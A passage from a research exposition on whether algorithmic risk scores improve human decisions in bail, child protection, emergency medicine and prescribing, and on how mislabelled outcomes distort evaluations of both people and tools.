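### Randomising who sees the advice

An experiment can avoid some of these assumptions. A court is unlikely to release defendants at random, but it can randomise whether the judge sees the tool's advice and leave the decision to the judge.

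*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail, which the person must pay to be released, or a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 of them, chosen at random.

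The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% when the judge had, so the advice had a modest effect on agreement. The judge still went against it 232 times, choosing a signature bond instead of the recommended cash bail in 162 cases and the reverse in 70.

To find out whether the advice improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues ask how each defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. They count a signature bond as an error if the defendant would have offended or missed court, and cash bail as an error if the defendant would not have. The second kind of error can never be observed directly, because someone who pays cash bail and stays out of trouble might have behaved differently with no money at stake.

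Randomisation provides a way around this, which some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose that each group contains 1,000 people:

| Judge's decision and outcome | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Signature bond, no offence | 560 | 555 |
| Signature bond, offence | 140 | 125 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

The advice reduces the number of mistaken signature bonds by 15. The number of mistaken cash bails is unknown in both groups, but assignment to the groups was random, so both should contain about the same number of people who would not offend on a signature bond. If that number is N, there are N − 560 mistaken cash bails without advice and N − 555 with it. Whatever N is, the advice adds five mistaken cash bails, so there are ten fewer errors overall.

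This counts both kinds of error equally. If a needless cash bail were three times as bad as a mistaken signature bond, the five extra would cancel the whole benefit. D'Amour points out that the two errors can also harm different people. In lending, for instance, the bank bears most of the cost of a default, while a mistaken refusal harms the applicant.

In the real trial, the advice made no significant difference to the judge's error rate for any of the three outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that, in cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, having the advice did not clearly make the judge better at overriding it correctly. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, likewise found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

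### What the trial cannot identify

Nobody in the trial had their bail set by the PSA alone, so its error rate isn't known exactly. The difficult cases are those where the judge set cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond. This happened in 89 of the 943 cases (9.4%) that judges decided without advice. In each of these 89 cases, either the judge or the PSA was wrong, and the data don't show which. If an evaluator used only the cases decided without advice and weighted both kinds of error equally, the difference between the judge's error rate and the PSA's could lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by also using the cases decided with advice and the other details in the files.

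Even with this uncertainty, they could conclude that following the PSA alone would lead to substantially more needless cash bail and, when the outcome is new violent crime, significantly more errors overall. The second result depends heavily on treating needless bail and a missed violent crime as equally bad. Only 5% of the cases involved a new violent crime, so by this standard most cash bail is a mistake, and the PSA recommended it more often than the judge imposed it. Someone who thinks a missed violent crime is many times worse than needless bail could reach a different conclusion.

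The method also judges each decision only by what would have happened on a signature bond. By the same standard, 30 of the 100 investigations in the child welfare example were right, although six of them prevented nothing. Separating the 24 useful investigations from those six means knowing what would have happened under both decisions, and Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this requires stronger assumptions than they make.

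Comparing the two groups also requires assumptions. The advice must affect arrested people only through the judge's decision, so the judge must not tell them about it. Advice in one case must also not influence the judge in later cases. A judge who had learned from the PSA which details to look for might look for them even when the advice was hidden, which would make the tool seem less useful than it was. Ben-Michael and colleagues included only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible. They present their results as an illustration of the method until the full data are available.

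Even the full data could show only whether seeing the advice improved the judge's decisions on average, not whether the judge was right in any one of the 70 cases where the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail.

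## When the decision-maker knows something the tool does not

A tool can be right most of the time and still give bad advice when the person using it has important information that it lacks. Suppose 1,000 families have identical files, and the tool gives them all a low score and advises closing their reports. In 50 of these families, a child will come to serious harm unless somebody investigates, so the advice is right for the other 950, or 95%. But 20 of the 1,000 callers tell the screener about a toddler left alone every night, and 12 of those 20 families are among the 50. A screener who investigates those 20 and closes the other 980 reports is right about 954 families. The tool's overall accuracy is no reason to follow it for those 20 families, because its advice is right for only eight of them.

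What the caller said is private information (Z), and having it doesn't guarantee using it well. Suppose the same screener also investigates 100 other families because the callers sounded upset, when a caller's tone has nothing to do with danger. About four of those families need an investigation and 96 do not, so her total falls from 954 to 862. She would have done much better by following the tool every time, although she had useful information that it lacked. (These totals treat a needless investigation and a missed harm as equally bad.)

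People can also misjudge which facts the score already reflects. An earlier investigation that a caller mentions is probably already in the county's records, so a screener who raises her estimate because of it may be counting it twice. Wildeman and colleagues studied transcripts from Douglas County, Colorado, in which caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the county's tool did not use those records. A caseworker who makes this mistake may give a parent's convictions too little weight.

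### A fault in the Allegheny tool

A software fault in the AFST, the risk score that Allegheny County's hotline screeners see, gave researchers a rare chance to test whether people notice bad advice. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, database queries wrongly returned zero for some of the model's inputs, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and found that most of those shown were correct or close. But some errors were large enough to add or remove the flag that stopped screeners from closing a report without a supervisor's approval.

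The study covers decisions up to December 2017, with decisions from January 2015 onwards for comparison. De-Arteaga and colleagues left out calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and families who were already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports, with 27,575 records for individual children. They grouped the reports by the score on the screen and, within each group, compared reports whose score was correct, too low or too high. If screeners had followed only the tool, they would have investigated all three kinds at the same rate.

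When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the other families. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores later received county services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Screeners also investigated families who should have had the flag at roughly the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

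They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they treated families with these scores much like families with correct scores. They investigated 66% of all flagged families and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

Screeners did pay some attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after introducing it, but the investigation rate for families whose recalculated score was high enough for a flag rose from 58% to 71%.

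### What the screeners had noticed

The fault did not affect families at random, which makes these results harder to interpret. In a 2022 follow-up, De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict the errors from the families' files. They also compared families with the same recalculated score, allowing for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. After an investigation, those with understated scores had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. The screeners may therefore have responded to signs of danger, which would be good judgement, without noticing that the score was wrong.

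The follow-up's findings on mistaken flags are less reassuring. Families with a mistaken flag had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated as similar families with no flag, and their investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This suggests that screeners gave in to some bad advice when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. However, only 41 families had mistaken flags, and the difference in investigations (p = 0.02) missed the study's threshold of 0.01. These findings are compatible with the earlier figures of 57% and 66%, because screeners can resist mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still investigate some families only because of the flag.

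The selective labels problem also prevents either paper from showing whether screeners were right to close a report, because the county offers services only after an investigation.

The screeners could open the same county records that the model used, and those records still held the correct values. The study is therefore good evidence that people can make up for missing or faulty inputs, but weaker evidence that they know things a properly working model could not learn.

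De-Arteaga and colleagues add that many of the screeners had learned the job before the tool arrived, so they knew how to read the records themselves. Newer staff might not do as well. The tool also showed no explanation of its score. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have discouraged screeners from checking the original records.

People may also be better at catching errors in one direction than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human mistakes had produced some incorrect recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. The Allegheny screeners showed nearly the reverse pattern.

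### Swapping forecasts between similar patients

Finding out whether experts have information that a tool lacks takes more than comparing their accuracy with the tool's. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain why with a simple model. The outcome is the sum of a recorded feature X, a private feature U and some random noise:

> Y = X + U + noise

The algorithm sees only X and uses it precisely. The expert sees both features, but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and is sometimes inconsistent:

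> expert's forecast = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

The algorithm can be much more accurate than this expert, yet the expert's forecast contains information about U that no algorithm could get from X.

Alur and colleagues therefore test whether the expert's forecasts are related to the outcomes among cases with the same recorded features. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
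2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two forecasts.
3. Count the errors in the altered data.
4. Repeat this many times, and find how often the altered data contain no more errors than the original.

If the expert has no useful information beyond the recorded features, swapping their forecasts for two cases with the same features should not change accuracy on average. If swapping almost always reduces accuracy, the expert could tell the cases apart using information that wasn't recorded.

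### Emergency doctors and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who arrived at three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract between 2014 and 2018. An emergency doctor decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, rates such patients from 0 to 23 using nine characteristics, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. American and international guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

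An admission counts as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Sending a patient home counts as an error if the patient died or had to be readmitted within 30 days. The table compares the doctors with simple rules for using the score.

| Who gets admitted | Share of patients admitted | Decisions that were correct | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
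|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

Alur and colleagues say the score is arguably more accurate than the doctors, but much of its advantage comes from admitting fewer people. Admitting patients who score above 0 is the rule that comes closest to the doctors' admission rate, and it is about as accurate as they were. A hospital that worries far more about sending home a patient who then dies than about wasting a bed might reasonably prefer to admit as many patients as the doctors did.

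For the swap test, Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine characteristics. In 956 pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have left the number of errors unchanged, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In 42 of the other 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need admission and sent the other home, and in two they had done the opposite. A split that uneven would almost never happen by chance (p < 0.001).

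The result doesn't depend on how the hospital weighs the two kinds of error, because swapping decisions within a pair leaves the number of admissions unchanged. Each of the 42 swaps would create one needless admission and one mistaken discharge.

The doctors therefore seem to have had useful information that the score leaves out and hospital records may not show, such as whether a patient was taking blood thinners. But at a similar admission rate, they were no more accurate overall than the score. They must have lost about as much accuracy elsewhere as they gained from that information, perhaps by treating similar patients inconsistently.

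### What the swap test can show

Passing the test shows that the experts' decisions contain information about the recorded outcome that no algorithm could extract from the same features. It doesn't show that any particular override was right, and it doesn't rule out a better tool that includes the missing facts. For example, a hospital could start recording whether patients take blood thinners and add that to the score.

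The test can also mislead when decisions affect outcomes, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge. A specialist may treat an admitted patient for a bleed that would have healed at home. The admission then looks justified, while an identical patient who was sent home recovers and seems not to have needed admission. This could produce some of the 42 pairs without any insight on the doctor's part. Alur and colleagues argue that problems with the outcomes are reduced in their data because the emergency doctor usually doesn't decide on the treatment and the data include readmissions.

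Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. The sample may be too small, as it nearly was here with only 100 pairs (p = 0.061). The experts may also be judging something the recorded label misses, in which case their skill would not appear in the result. Alur and colleagues warn against treating their test as a recommendation to automate a decision.

The method works best with a small number of features. For a tool like the AFST, with hundreds of inputs, hardly any two families would match. Pairing families who are only roughly similar could make screeners appear to have private information when they were responding to differences in the recorded data.

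### Bail judges who override the algorithm

Evidence from bail courts is much less favourable to human discretion. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges received an algorithm's risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. They often overrode the recommendation. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, so it was harder for them than for the Virginia judges to say that they were judging something else.

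A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or get arrested again. If releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 12 such cases, her choices raised the misconduct rate from 15% to 20%. For a more lenient judge who releases 90, they would use the 90 lowest scores, so her leniency alone would not count against her.

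The algorithm's 80 would include people whom the judge detained, so no one could observe whether they would have committed misconduct if released. Courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so Angelova and colleagues could see how misconduct among low-scoring defendants varied with the share that judges released. They extended this pattern to estimate what would happen if judges released them all. The estimate is important to the result because, without random assignment, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges being worse than the algorithm. Several ways of extending the pattern gave similar answers.

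They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They had similar experience and political affiliations to the other judges but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

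To find the source of the difference, Angelova and colleagues then trained new models to predict the judges' decisions from the information the original algorithm had. The best judges did better than the model of their own decisions, which suggests that their private information helped. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, so whatever they were responding to beyond the recorded details made their decisions worse.

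Some of the weaker judges' habits resemble those of the screener who reacts to a caller's tone. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct rates. In a survey about setting money bail, they rated demographic factors such as race as far more important than the best judges did. The best judges rated mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's ability to pay as more important than the weaker judges did.

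Some judges may have pursued aims that the law didn't allow, such as sparing people they felt sorry for. These judges would have failed at their legal task but were not necessarily bad at prediction. Angelova and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their findings, because they got similar results for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. But a new arrest is an imperfect measure of a new crime.

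These findings can be reconciled with the Dane County trial, where following the algorithm alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the algorithm at its own level of strictness, which counted against it. They also studied only one judge, who could easily have been among the better ones.

Getting judges to follow the algorithm more often may not by itself improve their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates changed little, and the judges soon returned to their usual behaviour.

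### Hiring managers, doctors and radiologists

Hiring also provides evidence of mistaken overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires overall. The comparison is fair only if the managers chose from similar applicants. Even then, some of the overrides may have been good, because the study compared average results.

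Medical guidelines differ from algorithms that score each patient, but they raise the same question about when to make an exception, and the evidence is mixed. According to Angelova and colleagues, Abaluck and others found in 2021 that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment could not justify most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Many doctors did no better than chance. A doctor could object that private information is hard to measure. Finkelstein and others found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors presumably want good treatment for their own families, so this may reflect expertise, though it could also be overconfidence.

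In a 2023 experiment, Agarwal and others varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they had contextual information about the patient. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary of the results, the predictions made a correct decision more likely on average only when the radiologists also had the contextual information.

One possible reason is that a radiologist who has only the image can add little to a prediction based on the same image, and has little basis for deciding whether the prediction or their own reading is right. The patient's history could provide that basis. However, the experiment used past cases, so the radiologists' answers did not affect any patient's care.

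### Mistakes that no private information could excuse

In all these findings, the person may have known something the researchers couldn't see, which could justify the decision. The economist Ashesh Rambachan has devised a test for decisions that would be mistakes whatever the person knew.

Suppose a strict judge hears 100 defendants who have often missed court before and 100 who never have. She releases 60 from each group:

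| | Often missed court before | Never missed court before |
|---|---:|---:|
| Released | 60 | 60 |
| Released and then failed to appear | 30 | 6 |
| Detained | 40 | 40 |

Nobody knows how many of the 40 detained defendants with clean records would have failed to appear, but a lenient judge's results set an upper limit. That judge hears similar defendants, assigned at random, and releases 95 of every 100 with clean records. Ten of those 95 fail to appear. Even if the other five would all have failed to appear, the total could not exceed 15 in 100. Six of the defendants the strict judge released failed to appear, so at most nine of the 40 she detained, or 22.5%, would have done so (ignoring sampling error).

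The people the judge released from the riskier group failed to appear 50% of the time, while the people she detained had a risk of at most 22.5% on average. Private information could explain why she released some people with bad records and detained some with clean ones, but it can't explain these averages if she predicted risk accurately and used the same cut-off for everyone. Everyone she released would then have a risk at or below the cut-off, and everyone she detained would have a risk at or above it, so the cut-off would have to be both at least 50% and at most 22.5%, which is impossible.

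The judge's remaining defence is that she deliberately used different cut-offs for different groups. If the groups had differed in age, she might have been lenient towards the young, as judges in Virginia were. The evaluator therefore has to decide beforehand which characteristics may affect the cut-off, and compare only groups that differ in other characteristics. Passing the test does not prove a judge's skill, because the limits on the missing outcomes may be too wide to reveal her mistakes.

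### Recent trials in child protection

The most recent field evidence suggests that a tool can improve decisions even when people don't follow it more closely. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 and used Colorado hospital records to measure harm to children. Teams of about five child protection workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal from home, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions.

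Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams had access to the tool. The overall investigation rate did not change, and the teams did not investigate children with high scores more often. Measures of how often people follow advice would therefore have missed most of the benefit.

Judging from notes of the meetings, one possible explanation is that teams with the tool paid more attention to facts it left out, such as family structure and recent changes at home. The score may have saved them the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the caller had reported. Grimon and Mills also suggest that the teams considered how much an investigation would help a child, whereas the score predicted only how likely the child was to be removed.

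Grimon and Mills's claim that workers with the tool would do better than the tool alone is less certain than their finding that injuries fell. Legal and practical obstacles kept them from including a group in which the algorithm decided by itself, so they had to estimate how it would have done. Their study is also part of a research programme led partly by the tool's main developer.

In a Northampton County trial, by contrast, supervisors' decisions moved in the direction of the risk scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who received a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services for them, with little change for lower-risk cases. Later reports of maltreatment fell. This is encouraging, but reports are a less direct measure of safety than hospital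 admissions, because they can also fall when a child leaves home and neighbours no longer see the child.

In Douglas County, by contrast, the score hardly affected decisions. Wildeman and colleagues studied transcripts covering 207 reports, some of which went to teams with access to a score. Only two decisions changed because of a high score, and scores and decisions were not significantly related. Caseworkers never questioned a score that matched their own judgment. Some of their objections to other scores were reasonable, for example that a social worker was already in contact with the family. But people who examine the tool's reasoning only when they disagree with it will miss the errors they share with it.

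### Why the results differ

The studies use different outcomes and make different comparisons, so they are less contradictory than they look.

| Study | Decision | Outcome | Main result | Differences among individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Investigating reports about children | Family received services | Screeners made up for many scores that were too low | Not the focus; the follow-up adjusted for them |
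| Alur and colleagues | Admitting bleeding patients | Urgent treatment, death or readmission | Doctors had useful information beyond the score | Doctors pooled |
| Angelova and colleagues | Releasing defendants | Missed court or new arrest | Most judges did worse than the algorithm | 10% of judges did better than the algorithm |
| Hoffman, Kahn and Li | Hiring | Quality of hires | More overrides went with worse hires | Compared managers by override rate |
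| Agarwal and others | Reading medical images | Correct decision | AI helped on average only with patient context | Average result |
| Grimon and Mills | Investigating reports about children | Hospital admissions | Access to the tool reduced injuries | Teams decided together |
| Baron and colleagues | Child protection services and placements | Later maltreatment reports | Access to the score reduced later reports | Average result |

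Some of the difference may come from the information people have when they decide. A hotline screener has just heard about a call and an emergency doctor can question the patient, so both have new facts that the tool lacks. A bail judge's private information may be less useful. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the best judges worked in the same courts as the others and found something that helped.

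The standard of comparison matters at least as much. The swap test checks whether people's decisions contain any useful information, while Angelova and colleagues measure whether the benefit of that information outweighs the mistakes. The emergency doctors passed the swap test easily but did little better than the score at a similar admission rate. The child protection trials compare people who have a tool with people who don't, so they can show that a tool helps without showing that the overrides are good.

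Pooling people's decisions can also hide large differences in skill. Suppose one doctor in ten can spot patients who need admission and the other nine disagree with the score at random. The nine would create about as many good pairs as bad ones in a swap test, so the skilled doctor's decisions could still make the overall result positive. The hospital might then wrongly conclude that its doctors in general had valuable private information.

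Measuring each person separately would solve this, but it takes a lot of data. If someone is right in 30 of 50 overrides, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, so they may be doing no better than a coin toss. If their true rate is 60%, an employer would need about 200 overrides, and the right answer for each, to have an 80% chance of telling their performance from chance.

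## How wrong labels distort the evaluation of people and tools

An employer who collects 200 overrides from one person will usually have to score them against recorded labels, some of which will be wrong. How much this distorts the evaluation depends on how many labels are wrong and which decisions they affect. If the wrong labels are spread at random, people look worse than they are at telling good advice from bad. If they fall mostly on overrides, a good decision-maker can look no better than the tool, even when she was right to override it.

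### Errors that fall at random

When a person and a tool give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so a wrong label always credits the wrong side. Take all the disagreements in which the label favours the tool, and let w be the chance that the tool was truly right in one of them, judged by the target outcome. Where the tool was truly right, the person switches at a rate equal to their true RAIR. In the remaining share, 1 − w, the person was truly right and switches only by wrongly giving way, at a rate of 1 − true RSR. The evaluator therefore sees:

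> observed RAIR = w × true RAIR + (1 − w) × (1 − true RSR)

The formula assumes that labels are wrong equally often whether the person switched to the AI's answer or kept their own. This must hold separately for disagreements where the AI was right and for those where the person's initial answer was right.

Suppose a person's true RAIR and RSR are both 0.9, and w is 0.8. Their observed RAIR is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. They rejected one in ten pieces of good advice, but the evaluator thinks they rejected more than one in four and concludes that they rely too little on the AI. In most of these apparent mistakes, the label was wrong and the person was right to keep their own view.

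The value of w depends on both the accuracy of the labels and how often the tool is right when it disagrees with the person. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, w is 0.8 only when the tool and the person are right equally often in their disagreements. If the tool is truly right in only 20 disagreements out of 100, it will be labeled right in 16 of those 20 and in 16 of the 80 where the person was right. Then w is 16 out of 32, or 0.5, and the careful person's observed RAIR falls to 0.50. If the tool is right even less often, a careful person will appear more stubborn still.

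RSR has a matching formula, with v as the chance that the person was truly right when the label says so. Combining the two gives:

> observed RAIR + observed RSR − 1 = (w + v − 1) × (true RAIR + true RSR − 1)

Each side of this equation contains the gap between how often someone switches to good advice and how often they switch to bad advice. If w and v are both 0.8, the careful person's gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 48. A colleague whose true RAIR and RSR are both 0.6 has a gap of 20 points, which shrinks to 12. The careful person still ranks higher, but the difference between them falls from 60 points to 36, so an evaluator would need nearly three times as many cases to detect it.

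### Errors that fall on overrides

A tool trained on a flawed label learns to reproduce its flaws, so the tool and the label are often wrong in the same cases. For example, doctors who override a cost-predicting algorithm because they know how ill a patient is will tend to do so in cases where the label is wrong.

Suppose the careful person disagrees with a tool 200 times, each side is actually right in 100 of those cases, and 40 of the labels are wrong. The table compares label errors spread at random with label errors that all fall on cases where the person was right to override the tool.

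| Measure | By the target | 40 errors at random | 40 errors on right overrides |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RAIR | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| RSR | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Person's score | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| Score from always following the tool | 50% | 50% | 70% |

Random labeling errors reduce the person's measured lead over the tool from 40 points to 24. When the errors fall on cases where the person correctly overrode the tool, each one counts the person's right answer as wrong and the tool's wrong answer as right, and the measured lead disappears.

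An evaluator can correct for some of this by having experts re-examine a random sample of cases, using the sample to estimate w and v, and then solving the formulas for observed RAIR and RSR for the true values. In the rescored example of 200 disagreements, where 40 of the 48 wrong labels were on overrides, w was 0.65 and v was 0.925. The correction raises RAIR from 0.50 to 0.62 and RSR from 0.70 to 0.73. Both are still below the true values of 0.67 and 0.76, because the label errors were related to whether the person switched. Sampling switches and overrides separately would remove that problem if the experts can judge the target.

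### A new interface that scores the same

Suppose the organisation redesigns the screen, and people begin to side with the tool in 90% of those 200 disagreements, regardless of which is right. The tool was right in 120 cases and the person in 80 when judged by the label, so people now get 108 + 8 = 116 right, the same as before. But if the cases are judged by the target, the tool was right in 84 and the person in 116, so people get 75.6 + 11.6, or about 87, right.

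| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disagreements settled in the tool's favour | 42% | 90% |
| Score by the recorded label | 58% | 58% |
| Score by the target | 72% | 43.6% |

An organisation that looks only at the label score would see no harm in the redesign, and might prefer it if decisions became quicker. It would even see an improvement if people were pushed to side with the tool 95% of the time, because the label score would rise to 59%, although the target score would fall to 42.8%. Guerdan and colleagues warned in 2022 that trying to reduce apparent under-reliance might encourage judges to abandon their own judgement for the tool's narrower outcome.

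Even with perfect labels, accuracy alone is a poor way to compare interfaces. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that a design can raise accuracy solely by making people follow more advice. If a tool is right in seven cases out of ten, following it every time scores 70% and always overriding it scores 30%. Getting people to follow the tool more often may therefore be beneficial, but the organisation has to know that the tool is accurate enough to justify this, and in the example the label makes the tool look much better than it is.

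Schoeffer and colleagues recommend looking separately at how often people follow advice and how well they choose when to follow it. Measuring both would give a warning here even if nobody knew the target. RAIR and RSR added up to 1.20 with the old interface. With the new one they are 0.90 and 0.10, which add up to 1, the same as for someone who switches at random. The evaluator could see that people had stopped telling good advice from bad, but not how much worse their decisions had become.

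### Staff rankings and retraining

Using the same labels to evaluate employees would reward the wrong one. A colleague who always follows the tool would score slightly higher than the person in the example, even though that person is right far more often when judged against the target.

Random errors can also make rankings unfair when staff handle different cases. Suppose two loan officers are equally careful, with a true RAIR and RSR of 0.9. One mostly sees salaried borrowers, for whom default is a good measure of creditworthiness, so w is 0.95. The other sees farmers, whose defaults often follow bad weather, so w is 0.7. Their observed RAIRs are 0.86 and 0.66. A manager would have to compare officers on similar cases to avoid mistaking this gap for a difference in skill.

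Comparisons between people and tools need particular care because developers trained the tool on the outcome used to score both, while the person may have been judging something else. This matters less where the law largely sets what the person must judge, as it did for the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied.

Retraining can make the errors harder to find. Suppose loan officers want to approve 100 applicants whom the tool would refuse. If the officers keep to their decision 58% of the time, the bank learns whether 58 of these people repay. If the new interface reduces that rate to 10%, the bank learns this for only 10 of them. The next version of the tool will then be trained on much less evidence that the last one refused good customers. Guerdan and colleagues note that models predicting re-arrest already perform worse for groups whom courts historically denied bail.

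Following the tool can also produce outcomes that seem to confirm it, because an investigation prompted by a high score can itself lead to a child's removal. Using staff decisions as labels wouldn't solve this, since screeners who all follow the same tool will agree whether or not it is right. Guerdan and colleagues recognise that feedback loops matter when decisions repeat, but the causal diagram in *Ground(less) Truth* covers a single round, so it doesn't show how quickly such effects would build up.

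### What experiments have left out

Few experiments would have revealed these problems. For their 2023 review, Guerdan and colleagues started from an existing survey of studies published between 2018 and 2021, kept those about decisions based on predictions, and added work from 2022 and recent preprints. Of the resulting 72 experiments, 66 treated the label as if it were the target, gave the person and the tool the same information, and assumed that decisions had no effect on outcomes.

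The other six each relaxed one simplification or added a complication:

| What the experiment examined | Task | Experiments |
|---|---|---:|
| Information the tool lacked | House prices | 2 |
| A label that mismeasures the target | Toxic online comments | 1 |
| Past decisions that favoured some kinds of case | Hiring | 1 |
| Goals besides predicting risk | Court decisions | 2 |

So only one of the 72 experiments dealt with wrong labels, and none examined several of these problems together, though the count is more than three years old.

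One of the 66 studies tested whether delaying the advice improved people's estimates of how many jellybeans were in a picture. The result may well apply to other counting tasks, but it provides little evidence about decisions at a child welfare hotline. Guerdan and colleagues suggest checking whether the experiment and the workplace have the same kinds of label problem before applying the findings.

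Laboratory experiments would be a good way to study wrong labels, because the experimenter knows the right answers and can deliberately corrupt some of them. Developers already test models this way. Guerdan and colleagues caution that such tests can create false confidence when the invented errors don't resemble real ones. An experiment with only random errors would miss systematic errors, which are the most damaging.

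### Having clinicians review each override

Hospitals have tried a more direct approach, asking clinicians to judge whether each override of a prescribing alert was reasonable. Prescribing software checks a doctor's order against a set of rules and warns about allergies, drug interactions or doses that are too high for the patient's kidneys. The order is the doctor's first judgement, the alert is the advice, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. The reviewers later read the patient's chart and compare the override with guidelines and the patient's condition. They can therefore judge an override reasonable even if it turned out badly.

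Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate overall, but the rate was 98% for duplicate drug alerts, 96.5% for allergy alerts, and only 2.2% for alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function. In an earlier outpatient study by Nanji and others, doctors overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of the 600 overrides they examined appropriate.

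In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 other studies and found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For drug interaction alerts in intensive care, reviewers in one study judged none of the overrides appropriate, while reviewers in another judged 84% appropriate. The share varied almost as much for kidney alerts. EHRIntelligence reported on a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where doctors overrode all 37,100 alerts that advised changing a dose because of kidney function. Reviewers judged 90.5% of those overrides appropriate, compared with 2.2% in Nanji and colleagues' study. The Boston reviewers also judged only 12.5% of the alerts appropriate, so poor alerts probably explain much of the high share of appropriate overrides.

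Two studies examined doctors who often override alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight and others) sampled eight overrides of drug interaction alerts from each of the 62 providers with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 68.2% of them appropriate, so a manager who treated a high override rate as proof of carelessness would often have been wrong. But the study had no comparison group of providers who rarely overrode alerts. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho and others) sampled 200 overrides of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys from frequent overriders and 100 from other providers. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of the 300 appropriate. They didn't know anyone's override rate, but they knew that they might be judging frequent overriders, which could have made them stricter.

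### Agreement between reviewers

Researchers usually report agreement between reviewers as kappa, which is 0 if the reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Study | Alerts | Overrides judged appropriate | Kappa |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nanji and colleagues, inpatients | Several types | About 60% | 0.96 |
| Nanji and others, outpatients | Several types | 53% | 0.89 |
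| Slight and others | Drug interactions | 68.2% | 0.84 |
| Cho and others | Kidney function | 29.4% | 0.93 |

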